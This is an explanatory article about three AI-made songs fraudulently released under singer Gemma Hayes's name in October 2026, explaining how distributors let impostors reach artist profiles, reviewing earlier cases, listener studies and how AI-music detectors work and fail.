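# The fake AI songs released under Gemma Hayes's name

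## What happened to Gemma Hayes in October 2026?

On Sunday 25 October 2026, three songs appeared on Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube as new releases by the Irish singer-songwriter Gemma Hayes. Hayes had nothing to do with them. She learned of them the next day, and all three were still online on Tuesday 27 October, when The Irish Times published an interview with her. An AI program probably made the songs, but nobody has published proof or publicly identified who released them.

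Hayes lives in west Cork, in south-west Ireland. She has made six studio albums and been nominated for the Mercury Prize, an annual award for the best album by a British or Irish act. Her latest album, *Blind Faith*, came out in 2024 to good reviews. Her music ranges from spare indie rock with touches of electronica to dense guitar noise. Listeners play her songs about 200,000 times a month on Spotify. The Irish Times describes her as a mid-tier artist, with a real following but without the support an international star can call on when something goes wrong.

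Musicians had been complaining about this kind of fraud for more than a year. In July 2025 a fan congratulated the British folk singer Emily Portman on a new album, *Orca*, that she had not made, according to The Straits Times' *‘Easiest scam in the world’*. BBC's *Fans loved her new album. The thing was, she hadn't released one* described a growing trend of AI-made fakes appearing on the official pages of real musicians, mostly established ones who are not superstars. AI-made music usually carries an invented name or imitates a big star instead. Profile impersonation is the term for deliberately delivering a recording so that it appears on the page of a musician who did not make it.

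### How recordings reach a musician's page

Independent musicians usually release songs on streaming services, such as Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube Music, through a distributor. Distributors such as DistroKid and TuneCore deliver recordings to many services and pass the royalties back. Engadget's *Scammers have been inserting fake songs onto real artist's pages on Spotify* (2026) lists Spotify, Tidal, Apple Music and Amazon Music among the places where a song sent through a distributor appears. A single delivery would explain why the Hayes songs reached three services on the same Sunday, but that is an inference, since The Irish Times named no distributor.

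The distributor's customer supplies the sound file and its metadata: the title, artist's name, credits, release date and some identifying codes. Listeners see part of the metadata beside the song, and the streaming platforms' software uses it to file the recording. The platforms receive 99,000 uploads a day, according to TechRadar's *AI music is fine until it starts pretending to be real people*, or a little more than one a second. Most come through distributors that rely on whatever metadata the customer typed in.

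The metadata largely determines which artist profile a song lands on. An artist profile is the page on a streaming service that gathers one musician's releases. Musicians can usually change the photograph and biography, but distributors supply the releases, even though the page looks to listeners like one the musician runs. Music Week's *Spotify rolls out Artist Profile Protection tool to all artists* explains that a song can land on the wrong profile because of metadata errors or because two acts share a name. Deliberate impersonation has the same result. The misplaced song then appears among the musician's real work and affects their listening figures, and the service may recommend it to their listeners. Maiberg (2026), in *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, reported putting AI music on a real band's profile as a test, about five weeks before the Hayes songs appeared.

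An AI music generator, such as Suno or Udio, is a program that produces a finished song from a short written request. Cross gives a simplified account of how one works in *The backlash against AI-generated music is picking up speed. Good*. Its makers first feed it a very large number of existing songs. When a user types a request, the program starts with one note, calculates from those songs which note is likely to come next, and continues until the song is complete a few seconds later. Many published music models instead predict short coded slices of sound, which is why they can produce the singer, drums and guitars together.

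Suno alone produces the equivalent of Spotify's entire catalogue every fortnight, according to Walshe (2026), in *AI music has become ‘the Ozempic of the industry’*. Most of that never reaches a streaming service. Engadget cites a figure of around 50,000 AI songs a day uploaded to Spotify, and Cross puts the number at 100,000 a day across the streaming platforms. Even the higher estimate comes to only 1.4 million songs a fortnight, against a Spotify catalogue of more than 100 million. People could put a song under someone else's name before AI music generators existed, as Engadget points out, but they had to make the song first, whereas one person can now produce and upload hundreds in a day.

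### The three songs

The songs under Hayes's name were *Taxi to Piccadilly*, *Champagne and Cheap Perfume* and *Melancholy in Stereo*. The Irish Times described all three as indie pop-rock. On *Taxi to Piccadilly*, a woman sings over bright, upbeat guitar rock, urging a driver to hurry through the traffic lights. The singer of *Champagne and Cheap Perfume* counts her missing pence and tucks loose threads into a tailored coat. Piccadilly and the pence suggest London more than west Cork, which has used the euro since 2002, though a London setting would not be unusual for an Irish songwriter.

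The newspaper thought the songs seemed designed to fool a casual fan. Hayes agreed, and it bothered her. The tracks have drums, bass, electric guitar and a female vocal, like her own records, and she said she would have preferred a completely different genre because then the fake would have been obvious. She called the result "bland, generic, soulless music". Neither she nor the newspaper claimed that the voice was a copy of hers. They described a resemblance in genre and line-up, which many other singers' records would also match.

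The credits on the fake songs list Hayes as playing drums, jazz horn and pedal steel guitar. "Jazz horn" is not the usual name of any instrument, since jazz musicians use "horn" loosely for trumpets, saxophones and trombones. Credits are part of the metadata, so most likely somebody filled in a form without knowing or caring what Hayes plays.

Another name appears in the credits as "Composer & Lyricist". Hayes said the fraudsters appeared to be from an Indonesian entity listed there, and The Irish Times added that whoever holds that credit would typically receive most of the royalties. The newspaper did not print the name. It is the only public lead on who was behind the songs, and a weak one, because anyone willing to list Hayes as a drummer could also list a false composer. Portman's case also involved an unexplained name. The BBC reported that the credits on *Orca* listed her as performer,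 writer and copyright holder, along with a producer, Freddie Howells, whose name she did not recognise.

### How Hayes and her listeners found out

On Monday 26 October, Hayes's manager was trying to reach her by phone and texted her to call because there had been "a deep fake AI thing with your music". When she went online, she found what looked like new music of hers on Apple Music, Spotify and her YouTube channel. "It just came out of nowhere," she told The Irish Times. "I felt sick."

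Hayes first thought that somebody had stolen her password. Her manager told her that passwords weren't involved, and that the songs arrive with her name on them, the platform accepts the name, and they get "tucked in" under her profile. This fits the way distributors deliver music. It would also explain the songs on YouTube, which takes recordings from distributors too, so a song can appear on a musician's channel without anyone logging in.

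Some of Hayes's listeners had learned of the songs from streaming apps, which alert users when a musician they follow releases something new. One fan commented on Hayes's Instagram posts that Apple Music had sent a notification about the release, and that the excitement lasted until the music started and it was plainly not her. Another, who had seen it pushed as new music on Spotify, listened to all three tracks in full, "trying to make sense of your 'new' sound". A third had thought that Hayes had gone off her rocker and was relieved to learn the truth.

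Both fans who mentioned an alert wrote that it had come "yesterday". If they were writing on the Monday, Apple and Spotify were promoting the songs to Hayes's followers a day before she knew about them. The Irish Times did not date the comments, so this order is likely but not certain. Hayes mentioned no warning from any of the services. Neither did Portman, who found *Orca* through the fan's message.

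These comments are weak evidence of how many people the songs fooled. People who write to a musician on Instagram are among her most attentive listeners, and they realized fairly quickly that something was wrong. The casual fans the songs seemed to be aimed at would have heard one in passing, perhaps thought a little less of Hayes, and not written to her. No play counts for the three tracks have been published.

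### What Hayes says about the harm, and what she wants

In the interview, Hayes spoke mostly about her reputation and did not raise lost income. "It discredits me as an artist," she said. She described the damage as subtle and said it grew each day the songs stayed up. She called the impersonation "unbelievably wrong and criminal". A listener who believes the songs are hers has no reason to object to the service or the uploader, and will simply conclude that she now makes dull records.

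She also said she felt she had lost control over her own networks. She is working on an acoustic album that she hopes to release in the new year. It will presumably reach her followers through the same alerts that sent them to *Taxi to Piccadilly*, and some of them may hesitate before they press play. Hayes did not say this herself, but her fans' comments suggest it.

By 27 October, Hayes and her management had contacted each of the streaming services, but none of the songs had been removed, even though Hayes said Spotify had been "very quick to respond". The Irish Times did not report how Apple or YouTube had replied, and it carried no statement from any of the three. If the songs came through a distributor, one upload put them on every service, while Hayes had to ask each service separately to take them off.

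Hayes said there was no standard protocol for a musician in her position. She did not know where to go or how to stop it from happening again, and she felt like "the guinea pig". But Portman had been through much the same thing fifteen months earlier, and so had the Australian musician Paul Bender, who found four fake songs on his band's profiles early in 2025. Bender later started a petition for better security that drew around 24,000 signatures, according to The Straits Times. Hayes's experience suggests that these earlier cases had led to little guidance that musicians could easily find.

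Hayes said the fraudsters picked her because major artists usually have software to block such releases, and she does not. She asked the services for a process to take such music down immediately. The request is reasonable, but a service would have to be sure that each complaint came from the real musician, or a stranger could use the process to take down genuine releases. Checking identity takes some work, and apparently nobody did it when the fake songs were submitted.

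On 29 October, two days after the first interview, Tabachnikoff (2026) quoted a further demand from Hayes in the Irish music magazine Hot Press: "Surely they should have systems in place to spot fake music". Hayes was asking the services to catch the songs without waiting for her to complain, which goes beyond quick removal. Tabachnikoff also reported that platforms such as YouTube and Spotify allow AI-generated content if it is labelled. A labelling rule does not meet Hayes's main objection. If the three songs had carried a clear AI label but still appeared as her new releases, her followers would have received the same alerts, and some would have concluded that she had started making music with AI.

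A search on 6 December 2026 for Hayes's name, the song titles and news of a removal found no report later than the one in Hot Press. It also found no removal date for the songs and no public comment on the case from a streaming service or distributor. The Irish Times did not mention a complaint to the Gardaí, the Irish police, and it is unknown whether Hayes made one.

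## How can a stranger put songs on a musician's own page?

A stranger can put songs on a musician's page by giving a distributor the musician's name and saying that the songs belong there. The distributor and the streaming services mostly accept this claim without checking it. The stranger doesn't need access to the musician's account, so a stolen password, which Hayes first suspected, is an unlikely explanation.

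### What the distributor asks

*Why Is It So Easy to Flood Streaming With AI Slop?*, an article in Hearing Things, describes the first step. John Ross of the band Wild Pink had found a party track he didn't make, *Vibe Check*, on his streaming profiles. The reporter later logged in to a personal DistroKid account, which cost $3.75 a month, uploaded the recording of their interview with Ross, and listed Wild Pink as the artist. DistroKid showed Ross's photograph and the name of his latest album and asked whether this was the right Wild Pink. The reporter said it was, ticked a statement claiming the right to sell the recording and another promising not to use anyone's name without approval, and stopped before pressing the final button.

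DistroKid had asked which Wild Pink the recording belonged to, but up to that point it had not asked for any evidence that its customer was in the band. Other distributors also ask which artist a release belongs to. According to iMusician's *How can I be sure that my release will be published*, customers who say they already have a profile see a list of artists with that name, along with each one's last release, and pick their own. This step works well for helping honest customers find the right page.

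Distributors check some things. Input's *Spotify is letting scammers rip artists off in plain sight* cites the music and technology writer Cherie Hu, who says it is their job to make sure the metadata is in order and to look for copyright infringement. A newly generated song can pass both checks because it need not copy an existing recording and a false name can be spelled correctly. Some distributors also threaten penalties. Identity Music's *Distributing to the correct profiles* warns that customers who give the wrong artist's identifier may lose their accounts, but this is unlikely to deter someone who opened an account to upload one batch of fakes.

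Time's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians* (2026) found that many distributors, including DistroKid and TuneCore, lack robust ways to stop people impersonating existing artists. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *Your favorite band has a new single?* (2025), reported that distributors often send songs on without any authentication. In Germany, taz's *Deepfakes im Musikmarkt* reported that distributors briefly ask which profile a song is for, but practically nobody verifies the answer. Some distributors do check identity, but an impostor can use one that doesn't.

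### How the service chooses a profile

Lopatto's investigation for The Verge, *Not even Spotify is safe from AI slop*, found that the process of getting music onto Spotify effectively runs on the honour system, with the distributor trusting its customer and Spotify trusting the distributor. The distributor DistroKid often passes a new release on to Spotify within minutes, according to Berklee Online's *Use Spotify and DistroKid Tools to Boost Streams*, and Spotify then typically takes two to five days to process it, which would leave time to ask the musician.

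Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube Music each give every artist profile a unique identifier. As CD Baby's *I need help with my artist ID* explains, the distributor's customer either selects an existing profile or asks for a new one. If the customer selects an existing profile, the distributor sends that profile's identifier with the release, and the service adds the release to that profile.

iMusician's *Why your release ends up under the wrong artist profile* compares these identifiers to social security numbers. A postal address is a closer comparison. The identifier tells the service where a recording should go, and it is public, so having it proves nothing about who sent the recording.

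When a release arrives without an identifier, the service has to rely on the name and other metadata. Acts that share a name are an obvious source of mix-ups, but a second CD Baby help page also mentions differences in spelling, accents or capital letters. *My release is on someone else's page, what should I do?*, a support page from the distributor Madel, notes that a release can land on the wrong page even when all the information the distributor delivered was correct.

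Identifiers were the remedy for these accidental mix-ups. Spotify's *Music mixed up with another artist* recommends distributors that can attach one to a release, which helps musicians with common names. But the distributor's customer usually supplies the identifier, so an impostor can use it to get onto a chosen page more reliably than by using a matching name.

On YouTube, CD Baby's releases go to a "topic channel", a page that YouTube creates automatically for an artist's recordings. CD Baby says it cannot deliver to a personal channel or to a musician's Official Artist Channel. But YouTube can combine a topic channel's releases with the musician's official channel, which may be how the fake songs appeared on what Hayes called her YouTube channel.

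### Was Hayes's password stolen?

An impostor can upload songs to a musician's Spotify page through their own account at a distributor. Musicians manage their profiles through a site called Spotify for Artists, but they don't upload songs there, so a stronger password probably wouldn't have kept the fake songs off Hayes's page. When Ross wondered whether to change his Spotify password, the Hearing Things reporter told him it probably wouldn't help.

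Two-factor authentication, which confirms a login with a second step such as a code sent to a phone, has the same limit. Spotify offers it for Spotify for Artists, where it protects only the login. Paul Bender, whose band had four fakes added to its profiles, said in Cebu Daily News' *‘Easiest scam in the world’* that streaming had fallen behind other industries in adopting such measures. "You just say: 'Yes that's me'," he said of the upload process. A second step would help if the distributor or the service sent the request to the real musician before accepting a release. Artist Profile Protection, Spotify's optional tool for reviewing releases, does something close to this.

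AI probably had nothing to do with getting the songs onto Hayes's page, although she also said in The Irish Times' *Gemma Hayes on becoming a victim of AI fraud* (2026) that such a release "can fool through AI". DistroKid's form accepted a recorded conversation as Wild Pink's new single, at least up to the last button.

No report names the distributor in the Hayes case, so this account of how the songs arrived is inferred from similar cases. Somebody could instead have broken into Hayes's own distributor account, although her manager ruled out a password problem. An honest mix-up with another Gemma Hayes is also possible in principle, but The Irish Times mentioned no such performer. Knowing the distributor's name would help settle the matter, particularly if Hayes had never used that company.

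### The 404 Media test

In September 2026 Maiberg, a co-founder of the technology news site 404 Media, completed the kind of upload that the Hearing Things reporter had abandoned. He gave the AI music generator Udio a simple prompt and got a song called *Riding High*. According to Engadget, he also used an AI-made album cover and sent the song out through DistroKid, claiming to be the real band.

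On 10 September, *Riding High* appeared as a new single by Lathe of Heaven, a Brooklyn punk band that knew nothing about it. The song was on the band's verified Spotify page and on its Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music pages. In a social media post that Engadget reproduced, Maiberg said the job had taken five minutes, which presumably covers making and submitting the song but not waiting for it to appear.

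Maiberg made little effort to disguise the fake. He wrote that any fan would have noticed at once that the song sounded nothing like the band's earlier work and that the singer was not Gage Allison. The cover did not match the band's usual style or logo either. A distributor and four streaming services still let it through. This was one upload for one band, so it cannot show how often such attempts fail, but it does show that a stranger could put a song on a band's page about six weeks before the fake songs appeared under Hayes's name.

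Spotify replied that protecting artists' identities was "a top priority", and that it was investing heavily in detection and prevention and working with distributors to stop bad submissions at the source. It also acknowledged that profiles nobody actively manages can be especially vulnerable. Amazon Music said it was committed to improving enforcement through better detection and monitoring, and that it regularly talked with partners and rights holders. In the replies as Engadget reported them, neither company explained why *Riding High* had got through. Maiberg concluded that neither the streaming services nor the distributors were taking responsibility.

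Lathe of Heaven's vocalist told 404 Media that making something with their own hands was one of the last reasons to make music. The vocalist found it "insanely disheartening" that anyone could damage the band's reputation by releasing "cringe garbage" under its name.

### Fakes before AI music generators

Maiberg wrote that the loophole had existed for years. In June 2020, well before Suno or Udio, the American indie band TV Girl found a new single on its Spotify page that it had not made. The song was generic electronic dance music with a stock photograph of clasped hands on the cover. Input reported that the band soon found similar fake songs on the pages of 11 other acts, all dated 25 or 26 June and with similar artwork. One of the acts was the British duo Her's, whose two members had died in a car crash the year before.

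TV Girl's distributor traced the single to La Cupola Music, a company in Barcelona. In Input's reconstruction, somebody submitted a batch of songs under the names of popular bands, and the delivery reused TV Girl's existing identifier when it should have created a new one. Hu suspected a metadata error. A dozen well-known indie acts were affected in two days, which is a lot for an accident, though Input did not establish who had submitted the songs. Spotify told TV Girl that technically anyone could upload a TV Girl song, since the band did not own the name. That doesn't explain why the song belonged on this band's page, though it is a fair answer when two bands happen to share a name.

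A larger wave came in 2024. Fake albums had already appeared on the pages of metalcore bands such as Caliban and Northlane when Lopatto noticed an odd new album by the band HEALTH, one of three in a single weekend. The next weekend, the same thing happened to the singer Annie. Other acts with one-word names had the same problem, including Swans, Asia, Gong and Standards. Marcos Mena, who leads Standards, complained to Spotify, which replied that the album appeared to be "mapped correctly to the artist's page". This was true only in the narrow sense that the metadata named Standards and the album was on the Standards page.

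The fake Standards album carried the label name Gupta Music. Lopatto found more than 700 releases under that label. Their covers were similar and looked AI-made, and most of the band names were single words, such as Living, Bedroom and Culture. Spotify confirmed that the fakes came from one source, Ameritz Music, a company that licenses recordings to streaming services. Spotify removed the music and ended the relationship over repeated violations of its metadata rules. Ameritz did not respond to Lopatto's request for comment.

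Lopatto concluded that the bands had been targeted directly, but the list of invented names leaves coincidence possible. Anyone who makes up hundreds of one-word band names will eventually choose one that a real band uses, and name matching could then put the songs on that band's page. Three fake HEALTH albums in a weekend are harder to explain by chance. Glenn McDonald, a former Spotify employee, told Lopatto that in either case Spotify should have treated the albums as the work of new artists, and then "it wouldn't matter".

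A stranger may be able to put songs on a musician's page by listing the musician as a collaborator, without claiming to be them. Also in 2024, an album by a one-man project called The Illusory Explainer appeared on the page of Joy Wants Eternity, a Seattle band that had split up in 2015. *AI-Generated Music Is Siphoning Streams from Artists in Seattle and Beyond* (Nikpour, 2024) reports that the album listed the band as a collaborator. That credit was enough to put the album in front of the band's listeners. The man behind the project, who lives in Iran, said he had named the musicians who inspired him out of respect and was not very familiar with music regulations. He also dismissed the suggestion that he had used AI. Salo, the band's former keyboard player, didn't believe him, and Nikpour received no proof either way.

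### What AI changed

AI made the fakes much cheaper to make and far more numerous. Andrew Batey, who runs the anti-fraud company Beatdapp, told Lopatto that fraudsters used to digitise old, obscure albums or slightly alter existing songs. Somebody might recognise a copied recording, but a generated song has no earlier owner to complain.

The French streaming service Deezer estimated in April 2026 that it was receiving 75,000 AI-made tracks a day, or 44 per cent of all new music, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'We were just being ripped off'* (2026). Most of these tracks don't involve profile impersonation, and nobody has published a count of those that do. The musical group Odette Child began keeping a list in July 2026 and had found more than 300 AI-made songs posing as other acts' work by mid-September, Engadget reported. The true number is probably a good deal higher, since this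 is only one group's tally. Sony Music had asked platforms to remove more than 260,000 AI-generated tracks by the end of September, up from 135,000 six months earlier, according to Music Week, but that total covers deepfakes of its artists wherever they appear.

In a blog post quoted in Music Week's *Amid concerns about AI fakes, Spotify trials Artist Profile Protection feature*, Spotify says that music landing on the wrong pages is an old problem across streaming services and that easily produced AI tracks have "made the problem worse". The post also describes the benefits of open distribution, which lets independent musicians reach dozens of services without a record label. Those benefits are real, but Hayes's fakes were probably distributed the same way.

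AI also makes it easier to make a fake resemble the musician's own work. The fake songs under Hayes's name were indie pop-rock with a female singer, while TV Girl got dance music that sounded like the background to an advertisement. Fraudsters do not always bother to match the music. The Berlin singer Tara Nome Doyle told taz that the songs released under her name hardly sounded like hers, but the cover was an AI-altered version of her last album's artwork, showing her scantily dressed on a beach.

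### How followers hear about a fake release

Once a service has linked a release to a profile, its software promotes the release as it would any other, so the uploader doesn't have to advertise it. Spotify notified each of TV Girl's 119,000 followers about the fake single released under the band's name. It also put the song in Release Radar, a playlist it generates for each user from new releases by artists they listen to. TV Girl had more than a million monthly listeners at the time.

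Lopatto found the fake HEALTH album through Release Radar too. Because a new Annie album seemed due, Lopatto also played the fake one, which was birdsong and vaguely New Age instrumental music. "There's all these mechanisms around assuming this stuff is correct," McDonald said.

Musicians often find out from puzzled fans who received the same alerts. Luke Temple's band Here We Go Magic had released nothing since 2015 when he woke up to messages about a new track under its name, according to Michigan Public. The British singer-songwriter Ormella released a live EP recorded in her living room, partly as a statement against AI music. A few days later, an AI song appeared on her Spotify profile. Time reported that fans wrote to ask whether it was really her, and that the fake overshadowed the EP.

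Spotify emailed Doyle's manager that new songs of hers would soon be released, and she knew at once that it was a fraud because she had no release planned. Many listeners can't spot a fake that way. A week before the TV Girl incident, somebody put a counterfeit single on the page of the psychedelic rock group Moses Gunn Collective, and a music blog made it the track of the day.

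## Were the songs made by AI, and how can anyone tell?

An AI music generator probably made the three songs, but the public evidence is circumstantial. Hayes knows she didn't make them, but she has no firsthand knowledge of how they were made. Detection software could have provided stronger evidence while the songs were online, but nobody appears to have published any results.

### The evidence in the Hayes case

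The Irish Times wrote that "the likelihood is" that AI bots, not "actual artists", had made the songs, but it cited no technical test. It may have meant such songs in general as much as these three, because the previous sentence is about the growing number of musicians fraudsters target. Hayes's manager also blamed AI in his text message, but the newspaper didn't report what he based that on.

Hayes found the music bland, generic and soulless. A musician's opinion is some evidence that the songs were made by AI, but plenty of human music fits that description, including the dance single that appeared on TV Girl's page in 2020, before Suno or Udio existed. The lyrics about taxis and missing pence are weak evidence, since a person could have written them. Odd credits such as the jazz horn suggest a careless uploader, who could also have uploaded music made by people.

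The time and money needed to make the songs are better evidence. People would need days and some money to record three songs with a full band and a singer, while a generator needs minutes. Relabelling old recordings, the method Andrew Batey described, also takes little time or money but is easier to catch.

AI songs are also very common among new releases. In November 2025, Deezer (2025) counted about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks arriving each day, or 34 per cent of its new music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reported about 90,000 a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads on the busiest days. The daily count was still nearly 90,000 in November, according to The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*. All these counts come from Deezer's own detector.

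No report lists Deezer among the services that carried the Hayes songs. But distributors send the same releases to many services, so the share of new songs made by AI is probably similar elsewhere. If so, before anyone listens to it, a new song of unknown origin has roughly an even chance of being AI-made. The odds are surely higher for a song uploaded under a false name, because a band that had worked to make a record would normally want the credit.

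Anyone with access to the songs could have tested them. On 11 June 2026, Deezer (2026) launched a free online detector that scans a user's playlists on 20 common streaming platforms. A fan who had added *Taxi to Piccadilly* to a playlist could probably have checked it in a few minutes. UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?* describes Quicksilver, a University of Chicago browser extension that analyses a song while it plays on any streaming platform.

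### A copied voice, a copied style or just a name?

An AI fake can copy a musician's voice, copy only their style, or have nothing in common with their work except the name.

In January 2026, the folk singer Murphy Campbell found what seem to be voice clones on her Spotify profile. She had recorded the songs but never uploaded them to Spotify, and something was wrong with the vocals. ITC.ua's *Фолк-музыкант стала мишенью для ИИ-подделок и троллинга авторских прав* reports that she concluded somebody had taken her performances from YouTube and made AI covers of them. Two detectors classed one of the songs, *Four Marys*, as probably AI-generated.

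*Orca*, the fake Emily Portman album, imitated her folk style in its instruments and lyrics, and its titles resembled ones she might have chosen. Portman said the AI had been "trained" on her earlier albums, Cebu Daily News reported. That is possible, but a written request for English folk songs with a female singer might have produced something similar. Portman said the album had fooled people despite the "pristine perfection" of its vocals and its "vacuous lyrics".

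Some fakes don't resemble the musician's work at all. *Riding High*, Maiberg's test song, sounded nothing like Lathe of Heaven. Paul Bender called the four songs on his band's profiles "bizarrely bad".

The Hayes songs best fit a loose imitation of style, since the reported resemblance is in genre and line-up, not in the voice. The uploader may have made all three songs by asking a generator for indie pop-rock with a woman singing. Or somebody may have generated a batch of indie songs first and then looked for suitable artists' names to put on them.

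A convincing copy of Hayes's voice would have been strong evidence of AI, because the main other explanation would be a gifted human mimic. A genre shared with her own music is much weaker evidence.

### Can listeners hear the difference?

Most people do badly at identifying AI-generated music by ear. The best-known figure comes from an online survey that the polling company Ipsos carried out for Deezer between 6 and 10 October 2025. It covered 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Participants heard three tracks and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer reported that 97 per cent failed.

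All three were rock. AI software made two of them, and the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

The 97 per cent figure is apparently the share of participants who failed to get all three tracks right, not how often AI songs fool people. A person tossing a coin for each track would get all three right 12.5 per cent of the time, yet only 3 per cent of the participants did. The choice of songs may have misled people, or Deezer may have counted "don't know" as a failure. Its announcement gives no results for the individual tracks. With only three clips, one unusually convincing AI song could account for much of the result. Deezer has licensed its detection software to other companies since January 2026, so it benefits when people doubt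 their own ability to recognise AI songs.

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) is more informative. It describes an experiment in June and July 2025 in which researchers at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil played people pairs of songs, each with one AI song and one human song. The AI songs had been posted on Reddit by Suno users. The human songs came from a collection gathered in 2019, so Suno could not have made them. Listeners could pick either song as the AI one, or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell". They didn't know that every pair contained exactly one of each.

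The researchers also used a fifth pair to catch inattentive participants. It consisted of the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song whose first line said it was not a human song. After this and other checks, 308 people and 1,232 answers remained.

Listeners picked one of the two songs in 57 per cent of their answers, and 60 per cent of those picks were right, so only about a third of all answers were correct. When the researchers paired songs at random, the picks were right 53 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure rose to 66 per cent for pairs of similar songs, and to 75 per cent for similar songs with lyrics. People did better if they had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music services, and older participants did worse.

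Similar pairs were easier to judge, possibly because listeners had a close comparison and could focus on small differences. Hayes's fans had something like that advantage because they knew her albums. They only had to decide whether the singer was Gemma Hayes, which is a different and probably easier question than whether a stranger's song is AI-made. Many listeners in the Brazilian experiment cited the vocals or lyrics as reasons for their choices, and those who focused on vocal and technical details were right more often.

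The AI songs in that experiment dated from July 2023 to February 2025, and generators have improved since. *Melody or Machine* (2025) reports blind comparisons in which listeners rated some AI songs as more realistic than human ones. It ranked the sources of the songs with Elo scores, a system used in chess in which each win raises a player's rating. The paper's own batch of Suno songs scored 1,014, against 902 for Suno songs from an earlier collection. Under the usual Elo formula, listeners comparing a song from each would judge the newer one more realistic about two times in three.

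### How a detector works

Detectors mostly look for traces too faint to hear. A generator usually works on a compressed version of a song, which a decoder expands into a full sound wave at the end. The decoder typically does this in several stages, each making several new values from every old one at regular intervals. This regularity adds small peaks of energy at fixed, evenly spaced frequencies. Image generators produce a similar flaw, a faint checkerboard pattern.

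The generator's design determines where the peaks fall. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for a single stage. A stage that takes in *f* values per second and puts out *k* times as many leaves ⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1 peaks, spaced *f* hertz apart, where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, a stage that turns 11,025 values per second into 44,100, the rate used on CDs, has *k* = 4 and leaves three peaks, at 0, 11,025 and 22,050 hertz. Several stages together produce a more complicated pattern, but the same design always leaves the same pattern, even after training on different music.

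Afchar and colleagues, at Deezer's research department, built a simple detector on this principle in 2025. Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work there too, describe its steps:

1. Measure how much energy the recording has at each frequency, and average this over time. The notes change during the song, but the traces stay in the same place.
2. Subtract the smooth part of the result, which leaves only the sharp peaks.
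3. Keep the range from 5,000 to 16,000 hertz, where the peaks are most useful for telling AI songs from human ones.
4. Train a classifier on many songs of known origin, so that it learns which peaks point to AI. It then gives each new song a score.

This detector was more than 99 per cent accurate in its makers' tests. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) applies the frequency analysis a second time, to the result of the first, which makes the regular spacing of the traces much easier to see.

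Other detectors learn from the whole sound of a song, without being told which traces to look for, and their decisions are harder to explain. Software can also examine the lyrics for patterns typical of AI-written text. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* that this method copes better with altered audio but is less accurate. It also tests only the words, so it can miss a generator singing human-written lyrics or flag a person singing AI-written ones.

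Deezer says the detector it sells misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. The detector can also identify which generator made a song. The French music research institute IRCAM reports 99 per cent accuracy for the rival detector it sells, with less than 1 per cent of human songs wrongly flagged.

### Where detectors fail

Simple edits can hide the traces. Playing a song 10 per cent faster raises every frequency by 10 per cent, so a peak at 8,000 hertz moves to 8,800, and a detector that checks for it at 8,000 misses it. Dugelay and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls when a detector misses AI songs or flags human ones. On songs from version 5 of Suno, the 2025 detector scored 0.998. When the researchers changed the songs' speed by factors between 0.7 and 1.4, the score fell to 0.008.

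They then built a detector that handles this. On a logarithmic scale, a change of speed moves all the peaks by the same distance, because log(1.1*f*) = log *f* + log 1.1. The detector slides a stored pattern along the scale to find the best match. After training on songs with altered speeds, it scored 0.986 on the speed-changed Suno songs, but only 0.279 when the researchers changed the pitch but not the length. It still usually gave AI songs higher scores than human ones, so a different cut-off might recover some of the loss.

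*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), also from Deezer's researchers, tested other edits that an ordinary user could make, including adding reverb or noise and saving the song in another compressed format. It found that detectors are generally not robust to such changes unless their makers design for them. According to Dugelay and colleagues, Cros Vila and colleagues tested detectors including IRCAM's commercial one and found in 2025 that lowering the sampling rate alone flipped the result for many AI songs. The companies may have fixed this since. Whoever listed Hayes as a jazz horn player seems to have been careless, so they may not have tried to disguise the sound.

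Detectors can also fail on songs from new generators. SpecTTTra, a published detector, had an F1 score of 0.965 on songs from Suno's version 3.5, which were similar to its training material, but 0.360 on songs from version 5, which it had not been trained on. Developers have to collect songs from each new generator and train the detector again. Training can be quick. Dugelay and colleagues needed less than five minutes on an ordinary graphics card. *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a Deezer announcement (Wendel, 2026), says the company can add almost any generator to its detector if it has examples, and has made progress on recognising generators it has no examples of.

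A detector of this type is trained to recognize the traces of particular generators and labels everything else human. A "human" result therefore means only that the software found none of those traces. If somebody had tested the Hayes songs and got that result, it would have been less likely, but still possible, that AI made them.

Detectors make different errors on songs that mix human and AI parts. Rigaud and colleagues took 150 real songs and passed the vocals, the backing or both through an AI codec, a program that compresses and rebuilds sound much as a generator's decoder does. Their detector had caught 99.79 per cent of fully processed tracks in an earlier test, with no false alarms. With both parts at their original volume, it flagged 99 per cent of the songs with processed backing but only 55 per cent of those with processed vocals. When the researchers turned the processed vocals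 down by 12 decibels, it flagged 12 per cent. Processed backing was probably easier to detect because drums and cymbals fill the high frequencies that the detector examines. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) likewise found strong traces in drums and guitar and weaker ones in vocals and bass.

A cloned voice over a real band is among the hardest fakes to detect. The Hayes songs would be easier to detect if a generator made every part, because they have both drums and electric guitar. Re-recording would hide more than mixing does, because if a band learned an AI-written song and played it in a studio, the recording would contain no traces from the generator's decoder.

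Researchers also have to keep detectors from flagging human recordings as AI. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) tests whether software can distinguish AI versions of songs from edited or processed human recordings. A detector that treated every unusual sound as AI would flag many ordinary remixes.

### How many human songs would a detector flag?

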